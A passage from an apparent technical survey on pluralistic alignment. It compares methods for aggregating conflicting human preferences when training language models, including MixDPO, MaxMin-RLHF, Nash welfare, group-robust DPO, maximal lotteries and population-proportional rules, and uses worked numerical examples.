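Pairs of answers from the same person also help here. Shirali and colleagues use them to estimate how much the value gap between two replies varies across people, and then correct the training objective for that variation, but a full solution requires more. They prove that if there are more than three types of people and every type labels every comparison, a broad class of methods that train the language model directly can find the highest average value across types only by discarding every comparison on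 which the types disagree. They recommend instead learning a separate reward model for each type and averaging the results, which takes more compute and storage.

#### Inferring strength from choices

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a lopsided vote implies a large difference in value. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, object that nearly everyone will prefer the reply without the error whether the error is an obvious spelling mistake or dangerous medical advice, so the votes look the same even though the medical error matters far more. Most datasets also contain only one comparison of any two replies, so there is no vote share to interpret.

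Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026), in *MixDPO*, try to infer variation in strength from ordinary comparisons. They start from direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO assumes that all choices respond equally sharply to a difference in reward. MixDPO instead draws this sensitivity, $s$, from a distribution that it learns during training:

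$$P(y \succ y') = \mathbb{E}_{s}\left[\frac{1}{1 + e^{-s\,(r(y) - r(y'))}}\right]$$

Imai and colleagues argue that when sensitivity is fixed, common but weak preferences can outweigh rare but strong ones. In a model trained with ordinary DPO, they found that education groups with fewer comparisons tended to have worse results than the overall average. MixDPO improved the average across groups on PRISM, a dataset of about 1,500 people's judgments, while the average across all comparisons stayed about the same. They tested on only 425 examples from each dataset, so the results for small groups are uncertain.

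MixDPO also uses one distribution of sensitivities for the whole dataset, so it cannot learn that the thirty in the running example care more about the choice between a and b than the seventy do. Inferred strength can also depend on reply length. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) shows that differences in length can change a fitted scale even when the strength of people's preferences stays the same.

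#### Asking people directly

Whitfill and Slocum asked five annotators how much they would pay to replace one reply with another, across more than 25,000 comparisons. The annotators reported that stating an amount took 6–10% longer than choosing a reply. A model trained on the amounts predicted new ones with 56% less squared error than a model trained on choices. This is good evidence that the amounts aren't mere noise, and it weakens the common objection that people can't give such answers reliably.

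Whitfill and Slocum set out to learn what a single developer wants, so their study does not show how to combine the preferences of a divided population. Across a population, willingness to pay depends partly on wealth, so a poor minority would count for less. Whitfill and Slocum divide each annotator's amounts by that annotator's standard deviation, which removes much of this bias but also any evidence that one person cares more than another about the questions as a whole.

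Even so, knowing which questions matter most to each person could help a persistent minority. Suppose seventy people disagree with the other thirty on ten questions. Each person divides 10 points among the questions, and the side that puts more points on a question wins it. If the seventy divide their points evenly, they put 70 on each question. The thirty can each put 2.5 points on the same four questions, for a total of 75 on each, and win all four. With ordinary votes they would win none. The thirty could lose this advantage if the seventy know or guess which questions they will choose and move their own points in response.

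Choices and payments also record only differences between replies, but a rule that helps the worst-off group depends on how well off each group is to begin with. In the running example, the max-min rule picks b, which gives everyone 8. If the thirty valued every reply 10 higher, at 10 for a, 18 for b and 20 for c, their choices and payments would stay the same, and so would the ranking of the replies by average value. But the worst-off people would now get 10 from a and 8 from b, so the max-min rule would pick a. Shirali and colleagues count this as a reason to prefer the average.

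### Whom the answer affects

Equal weights can seem wrong even when everyone's preferences are fully known. Suppose the hundred people rate an insult aimed at the smaller community from 0 (not at all offensive) to 4 (very offensive). If the seventy rate it 0 and the thirty rate it 4, the majority rating is 0 and the average is 1.2. Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) argue in *When the Majority is Wrong* that the targeted group is usually best placed to judge, because its members bear the harm and have the most relevant experience.

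Fleisig and colleagues' system first predicts which groups a text might harm. It then predicts how individual people would rate the text, using written descriptions of their demographics and online experiences, and selects the predicted ratings of people in the targeted group. The rating model was trained on a dataset in which five people had rated each text. Adding the personal information reduced the average error for an individual's rating from 0.88 to 0.69 points on a 0–4 scale. The full system predicted the targeted group's combined ratings 22% better than a baseline that did not model individuals.

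Asking about people's online experiences reduced the error by about as much as asking about their demographics. This is encouraging for privacy, since people may not want to tell a developer their sexual orientation or religion. But an error of 0.69 is still large on this scale, and the ratings are predicted rather than collected from the group itself. If the model relies on stereotypes about a community, the developer may mistake them for the community's actual views.

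Gordon, Lam and colleagues proposed a related method, jury learning, in 2022. It also predicts individuals' judgments, but an evaluator chooses the demographic make-up of a "jury", and the system reports a verdict and the spread of the jurors' predicted ratings. For the insult in the example, the evaluator might choose a jury with equal numbers from each community or one entirely from the smaller community. Fleisig and colleagues warn that the evaluator may not recognise whom a text targets, or may choose a jury that confirms their own opinion.

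Both methods give people unequal weight on a given question, though each person can receive extra weight on the questions that concern them most. The case for unequal weight is clearest when a text insults an identifiable group. It is weaker for the religious question in the running example, where members of both communities might ask for advice and live with the consequences. Someone then has to decide who counts as affected, and a majority could easily decide that its own members do.

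### Finding groups that nobody recorded

Developers often don't know which groups their annotators belong to. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell use the term hidden context for unrecorded factors that change people's answers, such as an annotator's beliefs or purpose. Their method, distributional preference learning, estimates a spread of possible scores for each reply instead of one score. A wide spread can indicate that a reply divides people. However, Shirali and colleagues prove that standard estimation methods can't reliably recover the variation between people from anonymous comparisons, so the estimated spread depends heavily on the model's assumptions.

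If annotators have identifiers, a developer can look for groups in their answers. The usual approach is to measure how often each pair of annotators agrees, then divide the annotators into a chosen number of clusters so that people in the same cluster agree as much as possible. The developer can then learn one set of preferences per cluster. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) takes this approach to subjective language tasks, using agreement between annotators to model their perspectives.

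Whether a small group appears at all can depend on the number of clusters. Suppose a hundred people answer ten yes-or-no questions and fall into three groups of 70, 25 and 5, with the members of each group giving identical answers. The two larger groups disagree with each other on four questions, and the smallest group disagrees with each of them on eight.

A common method, k-means, minimises the total squared distance between people and the average of their cluster. If two groups of sizes $m$ and $n$ disagree on $d$ questions, merging them adds

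$$\frac{mn}{m+n}\,d$$

to that total. With only two clusters allowed, the method has to merge two of the three groups:

| Groups merged | Questions they disagree on | Added distance |
|---|---|---|
| Medium and small | 8 | 33.3 |
| Large and small | 8 | 37.3 |
| Large and medium | 4 | 73.7 |

The method therefore puts the small group in with the medium one, although they disagree on eight questions out of ten. Within that cluster, the small group's five members lose every disagreement by 25 to 5. A rule that gives both clusters equal weight would help the medium group but not the small one. Allowing three clusters would solve the problem here, but in real data a developer doesn't know how many groups there are. Extra clusters also leave fewer people in each one, which makes it harder to tell a small group from a few unusual annotators.

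Demographic labels can hide a group in the same way. Suppose 50 of the hundred people are women and 30 belong to the smaller religious community. Ten women in that community disagree with everyone else. They are outnumbered 40 to 10 among women and 20 to 10 in their community, so a developer who checks results by gender and then by religion could miss them both times. Combining the labels would find them, but five traits with four categories each give 1,024 combinations, and a study with a thousand participants would average about one person in each.

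### Who is missing from the sample

None of these methods can learn the view of a group that did not answer. If a developer draws $n$ raters at random for a prompt from a population in which a group has share $s$, the probability that no member of the group rates that prompt is $(1-s)^n$.

| Raters per prompt | 30% group absent | 5% group absent | 1% group absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 34% | 86% | 97% |
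| 5 | 17% | 77% | 95% |
| 17 | 0.2% | 42% | 84% |
| 59 | practically 0% | 5% | 55% |

*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a dataset of standards that members of the public wrote for AI replies, averaged 16.7 participants per prompt. With 17 raters, a 5% minority would be absent from about 42% of prompts and have exactly one member on another 37%. One person's ratings cannot show whether the rest of the group agrees or that person is unusual. A developer would need 59 raters per prompt for a 95% chance of including at least one member of the group, and 299 if the group were 1% of the population.

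A group absent from one prompt may still influence the model through similar prompts. In a dataset of 1,000 prompts with 17 raters each, a 5% minority would have at least one rater on about 580 prompts. But this helps only if its members' views on those prompts predict their views on the others. The figures also assume that annotators resemble the public. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) gives the example of older adults, whose views on ageing can differ from those of crowd workers, who are mostly younger. If a group is 5% of the public but 2% of the annotators, 17 raters would miss it on 71% of prompts. Developers can recruit more people from small groups, but only from groups they think to include.

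*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, AAAI 2026) recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany for diversity, then tested how that diversity affected training. Each participant rated five replies to gender-related prompts on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness, which produced 27,375 ratings. These covered 1,761 prompt–reply pairs, with an average of 3.1 raters each. With so few raters, a random sample would include no one from a 5% minority on about 85% of the prompt–reply pairs. Clustering people by agreement would also be nearly impossible, since any two participants would have only about a one in a hundred chance of having rated a reply in common.

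Raters disagreed in 85.3% of cases, counting even one-point differences on a five-point scale. Men rated replies as 18% less toxic than women did. Black participants rated them as 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did, and conservatives rated them 27% higher on this than liberals did. These group differences come from a statistical model of ordered ratings and probably describe odds, not points on the scale. People within each group also disagreed, so demographic labels are a rough guide to their views. On a measure where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance, agreement about toxicity ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black participants.

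Ali and colleagues then trained seven language models on different versions of the ratings. Models trained on women's ratings produced slightly less toxic replies than those trained on men's, with a difference of 0.035 on the study's scale. The way the researchers handled disagreement had a larger effect:

| Treatment of disagreement | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
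| Average the ratings | −0.229 |
| Take the majority rating | −0.158 |
| Keep one rater's answer | −0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous pairs | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than taking the majority rating did. Part of this advantage could come from having more data, since there were about three ratings per pair. Keeping only unanimous pairs would leave about 250 of the 1,761. But averaging also leaves one rating per pair, and it did almost as well as keeping everything, which suggests that majority voting discards something useful. An average does not preserve disagreement either, since a 1 and a 5 become a 3, so the benefit may come from recording how toxic people found a reply. Five-point ratings also reduced toxicity more than yes-or-no ratings did (0.242 versus 0.198), which is consistent with this explanation.

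These results show that discarding ratings can make a model more toxic, but not that keeping them protects minorities. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini scored the trained models' replies by a single standard for everyone. By that standard, models trained on White participants' ratings were more emotionally aware than those trained on Black participants' ratings. Black participants were not asked which models they preferred.

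## Putting the worst-off group first

A developer who knows which groups exist and what each one wants can train a model to help whichever group is doing worst. The max-min rule picks the outcome under which the worst-off group does as well as possible. If each group $u$ has its own reward $r_u$, the rule changes the usual training objective to

$$\max_\pi \; \min_u \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r_u(y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

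Group sizes do not appear in this formula. In the running example, leaving the penalty aside, the rule picks b, which gives everyone 8. No mixture of replies does better, because the two groups' values add up to at most 16 under any mixture, so at least one group gets 8 or less. If b is not available, always giving a or always giving c leaves one group at 0, and the best the model can do is give each reply half the time, for an expected value of 5 to everyone. The thirty then get the reply they prefer half the time, and they would still do so if there were only three of them.

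The compromise, b, also wins more easily under max-min than under average value, where people had to value it above 7. Under max-min, it wins as long as everyone values it above 5, however large the majority grows.

### How the algorithm works

Chakraborty and colleagues turned this rule into a training method, MaxMin-RLHF. The developer chooses a number of clusters and starts with one reward model for each. The developer then assigns each annotator to the cluster whose reward model gives that person's choices the highest probability, refits each model to its members' comparisons, and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing. Like other clustering methods, this one can merge a small group into a larger one.

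The developer estimates how much reward each group gets from the language model's current answers, takes one training step to increase the reward of the group with the least, and repeats. Suppose the model starts out usually giving a. The thirty are worst off, so the first steps make c much more likely and b nearly as much. Eventually the seventy fall behind, and the next steps favour a and b. Both kinds of step favour b, so the model ends up usually giving b. If b isn't available, some steps favour a and others favour c, and the model hovers around an even split between them.

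### What the experiments found

Chakraborty and colleagues first tried the method on the GPT-2 film reviews, where a single reward had produced positive ones that were too long for the minority. The max-min model wrote reviews that were positive and short. The groups' preferences did not conflict, so this experiment shows that the method can find a review that suits everyone, but not how much each group loses when no review does.

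The tests on Tulu2-7B used two groups with opposing preferences. GPT-4 simulated 60 training users, 30 from each group, and the algorithm had sorted them all correctly by its fourth round. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which each trained model beat the original model by each group's standard. The comparisons again used 50 prompts, with GPT-4 as the judge.

| Groups | Max-min | Single reward, 1:1 data | Single reward, 10:1 data |
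|---|---|---|---|
| For a primary pupil / for a doctoral student | 57.5 / 60.0 | 56.0 / 52.0 | 55.1 / 45.1 |
| Brief / thorough | 54.5 / 56.0 | 53.7 / 54.0 | 54.0 / 46.0 |
| Friendly / unfriendly | 57.8 / 55.6 | 55.9 / 52.6 | 56.0 / 45.0 |

Chakraborty and colleagues describe the users behind the max-min model as evenly split, so the 1:1 column is a fairer comparison than the single reward trained on 10:1 data. Max-min looks far better than the 10:1 reward for the second group in each pair, but its largest gain over the 1:1 column is 8 percentage points, or about four prompts out of 50. Most of the other gains are one or two prompts, and chance could easily produce differences of any of these sizes.

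The win rates also suggest that the groups' wishes were less opposed than their descriptions. If they were exact opposites, any answer that beat the original by one standard would lose by the other, so the two win rates would add up to 100%. At 10:1 they do, to within about a point. Under max-min they add up to 110–118%, so the model must have improved in some way that counted under both standards. GPT-4 may have preferred better-written answers whichever group it was playing. Finding improvements that both groups liked is somewhat in max-min's favor, but the experiment provides little evidence about cases where one group can gain only if the other loses.

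### When the minority supplies little data

Although the max-min rule ignores a group's size, the accuracy of the group's reward model depends on it. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, reran the film-review experiment with smaller minorities and found that the two groups fared about equally under MaxMin-RLHF only once the minority reached about 20%, the share Chakraborty and colleagues had used. The error in a group's reward model shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of comparisons its members provide. A group that supplies 1% of the data can therefore expect about 4.5 times the error of one that supplies 20%, which leaves the developer protecting a poor estimate of what the smaller group wants.

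Mukherjee and colleagues' remedy is to learn a set of features from everybody's comparisons and use each group's data only to determine how much weight that group gives each feature. They tested it on three tasks, including film reviews and school mathematics problems. In the film reviews, the majority wanted short texts and the minority wanted positive and, to a lesser degree, short ones, so one review could please both groups. In the mathematics problems, both groups wanted correct answers, but their preferences conflicted because the majority wanted brief solutions and the minority wanted long explanations. The table shows the average score by the minority's standard.

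| Minority's share of the data | Reviews, max-min | Reviews, shared features | Mathematics, max-min | Mathematics, shared features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | not tested | not tested | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

A max-min model trained on the groups' true scores reached 0.808 on the reviews and 0.415 on the mathematics. Sharing features helped minorities of every size in the reviews. In the mathematics it helped the smallest minorities and hurt the larger ones, perhaps because an unusual group with enough data of its own does better with that data than with features learned mostly from the majority's. The plain max-min results are also erratic, since a 1% minority did better than a 5% or 10% one. The groups in these two tasks were scoring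 formulas, which are more consistent than people.

Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, give a mathematical guarantee for a similar method. They study $M$ parties, each of which may be a person or a group. Every party's reward depends on $d$ features of a reply, but the parties differ along only $r$ shared dimensions. With high probability, the error in each party's estimated reward is at most a constant times

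$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(r^2 + \frac{d\,r^2 \log d}{M} + \log\frac{M}{\delta}\right)}$$

where $n$ is the number of comparisons from the party that supplied the fewest, and $\delta$ is the allowed chance of failure. Adding parties shrinks the middle term, since everyone's data helps to identify the shared dimensions. The first term falls only when the smallest party supplies more data, and halving the whole bound takes four times as many comparisons from it.

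The guarantee for the final policy shrinks at the same rate whether the developer maximises the average value, the worst-off party's value or something in between. A lack of minority data is therefore a problem for any rule that needs to know what each group wants, not just max-min. The guarantee also requires data that covers the kinds of replies the best policy would give, which an old set of comparisons may not include.

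### Between the average and the worst-off

A developer doesn't have to choose between average value and max-min. Zhong and colleagues use a family of rules that contains both. If a policy gives party $m$ a value of $v_m$, the rule maximises

$$W_\alpha = \left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} v_m^{\alpha}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

At $\alpha = 1$ the formula gives the average. As $\alpha$ falls, low values count for more. At $\alpha = 0$ the formula becomes the geometric mean, so the rule maximises the product of the parties' values, called Nash welfare, which is zero if any party gets nothing. As $\alpha$ approaches $-\infty$, only the lowest value counts, which is max-min.

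With b removed from the running example and each of the hundred people treated as a party, the model gives a and c in the ratio $(70/30)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$ to 1:

| $\alpha$ | Rule | Share of answers that are c |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Average value | 0% |
| 0.5 | | 16% |
| 0 | Nash welfare | 30% |
| −1 | | 40% |
| towards minus infinity | Max-min | 50% |

Nash welfare gives the thirty exactly their proportional share only because each person counts as a party. Zhong and colleagues give every party equal weight, so if the developer treats each community as one party, Nash welfare also splits the answers evenly. Deciding who counts as a party can therefore matter as much as choosing the rule.

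Nash welfare also handles a weak compromise differently from average value and max-min. Suppose b is available but everyone values it at only 6. Maximizing average value selects a, which gives the seventy 10 and the thirty nothing. Max-min selects b, which gives everyone 6. Maximizing Nash welfare, counting each person, results in b three quarters of the time and a the rest, which gives the seventy 7 and the thirty 4.5 on average.

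Multiplying values makes the result depend on where zero is set. Suppose b is removed again and everyone's value for every reply rises by 10. Nobody's preferences change, but Nash welfare now chooses reply a every time and the thirty lose their share. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that the constant they add to keep all values positive can change which policy wins. Their guarantees for these three rules also cover only policies that give one fixed reply to each prompt, so they don't apply to an even split between a and c on a single question.

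An intermediate rule may protect the worst-off group better than max-min. *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) compared taking the minimum, the average or the maximum of the groups' rewards with a rule that adapts during training. The adaptive rule achieved the highest score for the worst-served group. This may be because a model trained on whichever score is currently lowest fits random errors in a single group's scores.

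### Learning every group equally well

A related method puts the worst-off group first without fitting separate reward models. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, start from direct preference optimisation. They give each group $g$ a weight $w_g$ and minimise the loss under the least favourable weights:

$$\min_\pi \max_{w} \sum_g w_g\, \mathcal{L}_g(\pi)$$

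The loss $\mathcal{L}_g$ measures how badly the model predicts group $g$'s choices. Groups with a high accumulated loss gain weight during training, and a correction for group size stops a group from losing influence just because it supplied few comparisons.

Ramesh and colleagues tested this on Gemma-2B, a small open model, with survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. The method lowered the loss for the worst-served country and narrowed the gap between countries. If the paper numbers the countries in the order it lists them, the two worst served were Egypt and Japan, even though Japan supplied the most data. A group can be badly served for reasons other than its size, and adding weight to small groups would miss such a group.

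However, the experiment did not force the countries to compromise, because each prompt names the group it comes from and the model can learn to answer a for one community and c for the other. The method makes the model equally good at serving each group, but it does not determine what the model should say when everyone must get the same reply. The preferred answer for each country in the training data was also that country's most popular answer, so minorities within a country had no influence.

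A high loss can also have a harmless cause. If a group's members split evenly on a question, even a perfect model has an average loss of $\log 2$, or 0.69, on that group, while its loss on a unanimous group can approach zero. The method may then keep giving weight to a divided group after the model has learned all it can about it. Ramesh and colleagues admit that focusing on the worst case can be too cautious, and they offer a setting that balances worst-case loss against average loss, though how to choose that setting remains open.

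### Which groups, and on whose scale

Max-min protects only the groups that the developer recognises. Suppose 70 people want reply a, 25 want reply c and 5 want reply d, and each person values their favourite at 10 and the others at 0. If the developer treats these as three groups, max-min produces each reply a third of the time, so the 5 people get as much as the 70. If the developer puts the 25 and the 5 in one group, that group's average value is 8.3 for c and 1.7 for d. Max-min then produces reply a in 45% of cases, reply c in 55% and reply d in none.

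A good answer to part of this objection is that a majority can't gain by splitting itself up, because two clusters with identical preferences have the same effect as one. A cluster with a new view does change the result, and even a tiny one can claim a large share. A minimum size for groups would limit this, but it would also exclude small groups with good claims. Treating every individual as a group avoids drawing boundaries, but it would let one person with an unusual view claim as much as the five do here.

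It is harder to identify the worst-off group, because comparisons record only differences in value between replies. With b removed, adding 5 to the seventy's value for every reply changes none of their choices, but it makes max-min give c 75% of the time instead of 50%. Mukherjee and colleagues state a theorem that the worst-off group is the one whose ideal model would spread its answers most evenly. This can't be true in general, because adding a constant to a group's values leaves its ideal model the same but can change which group is worst off.

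The developer has to set a common scale by some other means. One option is to measure each group's gain over the original model. But if that model always gives a, any change makes the seventy worse off, so max-min would keep giving a. Another option is to rate each group's worst reply 0 and its best reply 1. Max-min then picks b, but this scale assumes that every group has the same amount at stake. Nash welfare only partly avoids the problem. Doubling one group's values doesn't change which reply it selects, so the groups' scales don't need a comparable unit, but they still need a comparable zero.

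### What the rule costs everyone else

Max-min ignores how much the better-off groups lose. Suppose 99 people value response a at 10 and response b at 1, while one person values a at 0 and b at 1. Max-min always gives b. Ninety-nine people lose 9 each so that one person gains 1, and the average falls from 9.9 to 1. This is a serious objection to max-min as a general rule for a model that answers millions of ordinary questions.

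A defender could reply that the 0 might stand for a dangerous answer or a grave insult, and that most people would accept a duller reply to prevent it. But this supports a guaranteed minimum, with the developer free to serve everyone else once all groups have reached it, rather than continuing to favour the lowest group however well off it is. Nash welfare also avoids the extreme result, giving b about 1% of the time in this example when each person is counted.

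The rule can also reward a group for understating how much it values a compromise. In the running example, suppose the thirty rate b at 4 instead of 8. Max-min then picks b 71% of the time and c 29%, which raises the thirty's true value from 8 to 8.6 and lowers the seventy's to 5.7. If the thirty rate b at 0, the rule drops b and picks a and c half the time each, which leaves both groups with 5, less than they get when the thirty report honestly. Zhong and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis by Kleine Buening and colleagues, which shows that methods of this kind, including their own, don't guarantee that honesty is the best strategy.

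A group with hateful views poses a different problem, because it may report its preferences honestly. Max-min prioritizes whichever group has the lowest score, whether or not that group deserves protection. Zhong and colleagues leave it to someone outside the method to choose the parties, weight them and decide which preferences are admissible. A developer who uses max-min therefore needs a separate way to decide which demands count.

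### Choosing a principle without knowing one's position

The best-known argument for putting the worst-off first comes from the philosopher John Rawls. He asked what principles people would choose from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their position in society, and argued that they would give priority to the worst-off. The economist John Harsanyi predicted that they would instead maximise the overall return.

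If people in the running example don't know which community they will belong to, Harsanyi's and Rawls's arguments both favour b. If b isn't available, Harsanyi's approach picks always giving a, which has an expected value of 7 for someone with a 70% chance of joining the larger community. Rawls's approach picks the even split, which is worth 5 to members of either community.

Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, tested the idea in five online studies with 2,508 participants. Each participant joined a group of four that harvested trees from fields of differing richness, with help from an AI assistant. The other three members were computer programs, though most studies presented them as people. Participants told the assistant either to help the most disadvantaged players or to collect as many trees as possible, which meant helping those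 with the richest fields. Only some participants knew which field was theirs when they chose.

In the first study, the odds of choosing to help the disadvantaged were 9.3 times higher behind the veil (plausible range 2.7 to 37.6). The figures from two larger studies, 2.6 and 2.2, are probably better guides. The veil still had an effect in another study, where participants knew that the other players were programs. It had no significant effect in the last study, where participants saw charts of the outcomes but the principles were labelled only "Principle A" and "Principle B". The wording of a principle may therefore also influence people's choices.

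Weidinger and colleagues then gave participants a new field and asked them to choose again. In the second study, 66% of those who had chosen to help the disadvantaged from behind the veil stuck with that choice when it was now against their own interest, compared with only 30% of those who had first made it knowing their position. This is useful evidence for anyone who wants principles that people will still accept once they know how they are affected. Participants often mentioned fairness when explaining their choices, and these mentions predicted the choices much better than attitudes to risk did. But participants gave their explanations after choosing, so some may have been justifying a decision made for other reasons.

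The studies give only limited support to max-min as a rule for language models. The participants all lived in the United Kingdom and could choose between only two principles. In the real-time version of the game, the assistant's help for the disadvantaged went mainly to two of the four players. Participants did not have to decide whether a large majority should give up a lot for a small minority. Weidinger and colleagues note that earlier experiments by Frohlich and colleagues found support for hybrid principles, which combine a guaranteed minimum for everyone with the goal of raising the total.

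The veil can also lead people away from prioritising the worst-off. Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019) found in *Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good* that the veil made people more likely to choose the greatest total benefit in a medical dilemma, a real charity donation and a policy question about self-driving cars. The two sets of results are compatible if people behind the veil judge each trade-off on its merits. In the harvesting game, maximising the total meant giving more to players who already had the most.

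The disadvantaged players also differed from the others only in how many trees they had, and everyone wanted more trees. In the running example, the two communities want different things. To choose fairly between a and c from behind a veil, people would have to imagine holding another community's religious beliefs, which is much harder than imagining having fewer trees.

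## Dividing a model's answers in proportion to the population

The max-min rule gives a group of three people as much influence as a group of thirty. Random dictatorship, a lottery that adopts the first choice of one randomly drawn person, gives each group influence in proportion to its size. In the running example, a model that drew a new person for every answer would choose option a 70% of the time and option c 30%.

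Under random dictatorship, a person gains nothing by misreporting their preference. Their report matters only if the lottery picks them, and the model then gives the reply they named, so naming anything but their favourite can only hurt them. A bloc with a shared favourite cannot gain either, and nothing the seventy report can reduce the thirty's share of the answers. By contrast, Feffer and colleagues showed that when a developer averages people's preference vectors, a majority can exaggerate its preferences to win every dispute it would otherwise have lost.

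### Lotteries that still favour the majority

A rule can choose answers at random without dividing them in proportion to the population. A maximal lottery, for example, assigns probabilities to the possible replies so that, on average, people prefer a reply drawn from it at least half the time when compared with a reply drawn from any other set of probabilities. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015) traces the idea to work by Kreweras in 1965 and Fishburn in 1984.

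Nash learning from human feedback trains a language model towards such a lottery. The developer fits a model that predicts which of two replies people prefer, instead of one that gives each reply a single score, and then trains the language model to produce replies that people are predicted to prefer over those of its earlier versions. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues proved in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) that this training approximates a maximal lottery. *Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks* (2026) explains that the match is exact only when there is no penalty for moving away from the original model.

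If there is a Condorcet winner, a maximal lottery always gives that reply. When people split 51–49 between two replies, the 49% never get the one they prefer, and in the running example the model always gives a. The lottery picks at random only when there is no such winner, for instance when majority preferences form a cycle. Suppose 45 people rank the replies a, b, c, 35 rank them b, c, a, and 20 rank them c, a, b. Majorities then prefer a to b, b to c, and c to a. The maximal lottery gives a 60% of the time, b 10% and c 30%, so the model gives c three times as often as b, even though only 20 people rank c first and 35 rank b first.

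A reply can win without being the favourite of a majority. Kim and colleagues describe a population in which each reply is the favourite of a group of nearly equal size, and each group is evenly divided over the other replies. With ten replies, the favourite of a group with barely more than a tenth of the population would narrowly win every comparison. A model trained with Nash learning would then give that reply every time, as would a model trained in the ordinary way on pooled ratings without a penalty.

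Maura-Rivero and colleagues consider it a strength when an aggregation rule follows the majority. In their example, two people rank three colours red, green, blue, and three people rank them blue, red, green. The Borda rule picks red by 7 points to 6, which they count as a failure because three of the five people rank blue first. But red is a compromise that protects the minority, since nobody ranks it last, while the two people in the minority rank blue last.

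A stronger argument for maximal lotteries is that no other rule has a better worst-case guarantee of average value when each person supplies one anonymous comparison, at least if people's choices closely follow their values. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof of this in their 2026 survey. The result is a good reason to prefer Nash learning to a single reward model, but it does not cover how the value is distributed among people.

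### Sharing answers when first choices are unknown

For a developer who has only a pairwise table, Kim and colleagues replace random dictatorship with a rule that gives each reply $y_i$ a probability in proportion to its ceiling $u_i$, the largest share of people who could like it best:

$$\pi(y_i) = \frac{u_i}{\sum_j u_j}$$

In the running example the ceilings are 0.7, 0.3 and 0.3, which add up to 1.3. The model therefore gives answer a about 54% of the time, and b and c about 23% each. The seventy and the thirty each get 77% of their proportional share, and the rest of the answers are b, which is nobody's favourite. Since no group can be larger than its ceiling, the developer can calculate from the table that each group will get at least 1/1.3, or 77%, of its share in any population that fits it.

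Kim and colleagues call the requirement behind the method population-proportional alignment. If $w_i$ is the share of people who like $y_i$ best, a rule meets the requirement at level $\alpha$ when

$$\pi(y_i) \ge \alpha\, w_i \quad \text{for every reply } y_i$$

At $\alpha = 1$, every group gets its full share. The axiom is weak because any level above zero satisfies it. A model that chose evenly among ten replies, regardless of anyone's preferences, would meet it at a level of at least 0.1, so the level a rule reaches matters far more than whether it satisfies the axiom.

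The method also limits what a group can gain by misreporting. If the people who like $y_k$ best change their reported rankings, the probability of $y_k$ can rise no higher than

$$\frac{u_k}{u_k + 1 - w_k} \;\le\; \frac{1 + w_k}{2}$$

The looser limit on the right would allow a group that makes up 30% of the population up to 65% of the answers. In the running example, the tighter limit caps the thirty at 30%. They can reach that share by pretending to rank b last, which lowers b's ceiling to zero. But they would then lose the 23% of answers that used to be b, and their average value would fall from 4.2 to 3. Kim and colleagues count only how often a group gets its favourite, so this loss would be a gain by their measure of manipulation.

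Other rules are much more vulnerable to people misreporting their preferences. In one of Kim and colleagues' examples, 45% of people rank their second choice last, and under the Borda rule the model goes from never giving their favourite answer to always giving it. In another, which uses Nash learning, a third of the population gets its favourite answer nearly every time by misreporting how it ranks two answers it doesn't want.

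Kim and colleagues prove that no rule can be proportional and also always pick the Condorcet winner when there is one. The proof needs only two replies. If seventy people prefer a and thirty prefer c, a rule that always picks the Condorcet winner gives a every time. The thirty who prefer c get none of the answers, so $\alpha$ must be zero. Better data would not remove the conflict, which exists even when the developer knows every person's full ranking.

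The two aims can still be traded against each other. Kim and colleagues multiply each ceiling by $e^{\kappa u_i}$ before dividing up the answers, where $\kappa$ controls how strongly the model favours replies with high ceilings. At $\kappa = 0$ the method is unchanged. At $\kappa = 5$, the model in the running example gives answer a 90% of the time, and this share approaches 100% as $\kappa$ grows.

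### How proportional the trained models were

Kim and colleagues first tested the method on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. In the table, the win rate is the chance that a random person prefers the recommended film to one picked uniformly at random from the 20. Proportionality is what the worst-served group received divided by its share.

| Method | Win rate | Proportionality |
|---|---|---|
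| Proportional method, κ = 0 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| Proportional method, highest κ | 0.78 | 0 |
| Single reward model | 0.78 | 0 |
| Nash learning | 0.77 | 0 |

Random recommendations would have a win rate of 0.50, so the proportional version gives up almost two thirds of the possible improvement over chance. Part of this shortfall is unavoidable, because a film that suits an unusual taste will lose most comparisons. The loose ceilings probably added to it by giving probability to films that few people liked best.

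The results for language models are much weaker. Kim and colleagues used simulated preferences to train Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to name a favourite colour from a list of ten. They also trained it to answer general prompts for two simulated groups, making up 80% and 20% of the population. In one version the groups wanted answers suited to a primary school pupil or a doctoral student, and in the other they wanted friendly or unfriendly answers. The table compares proportionality at $\kappa = 0$ with the scores for ordinary direct preference optimisation (DPO) and for a model that gives each kind of answer equally often.

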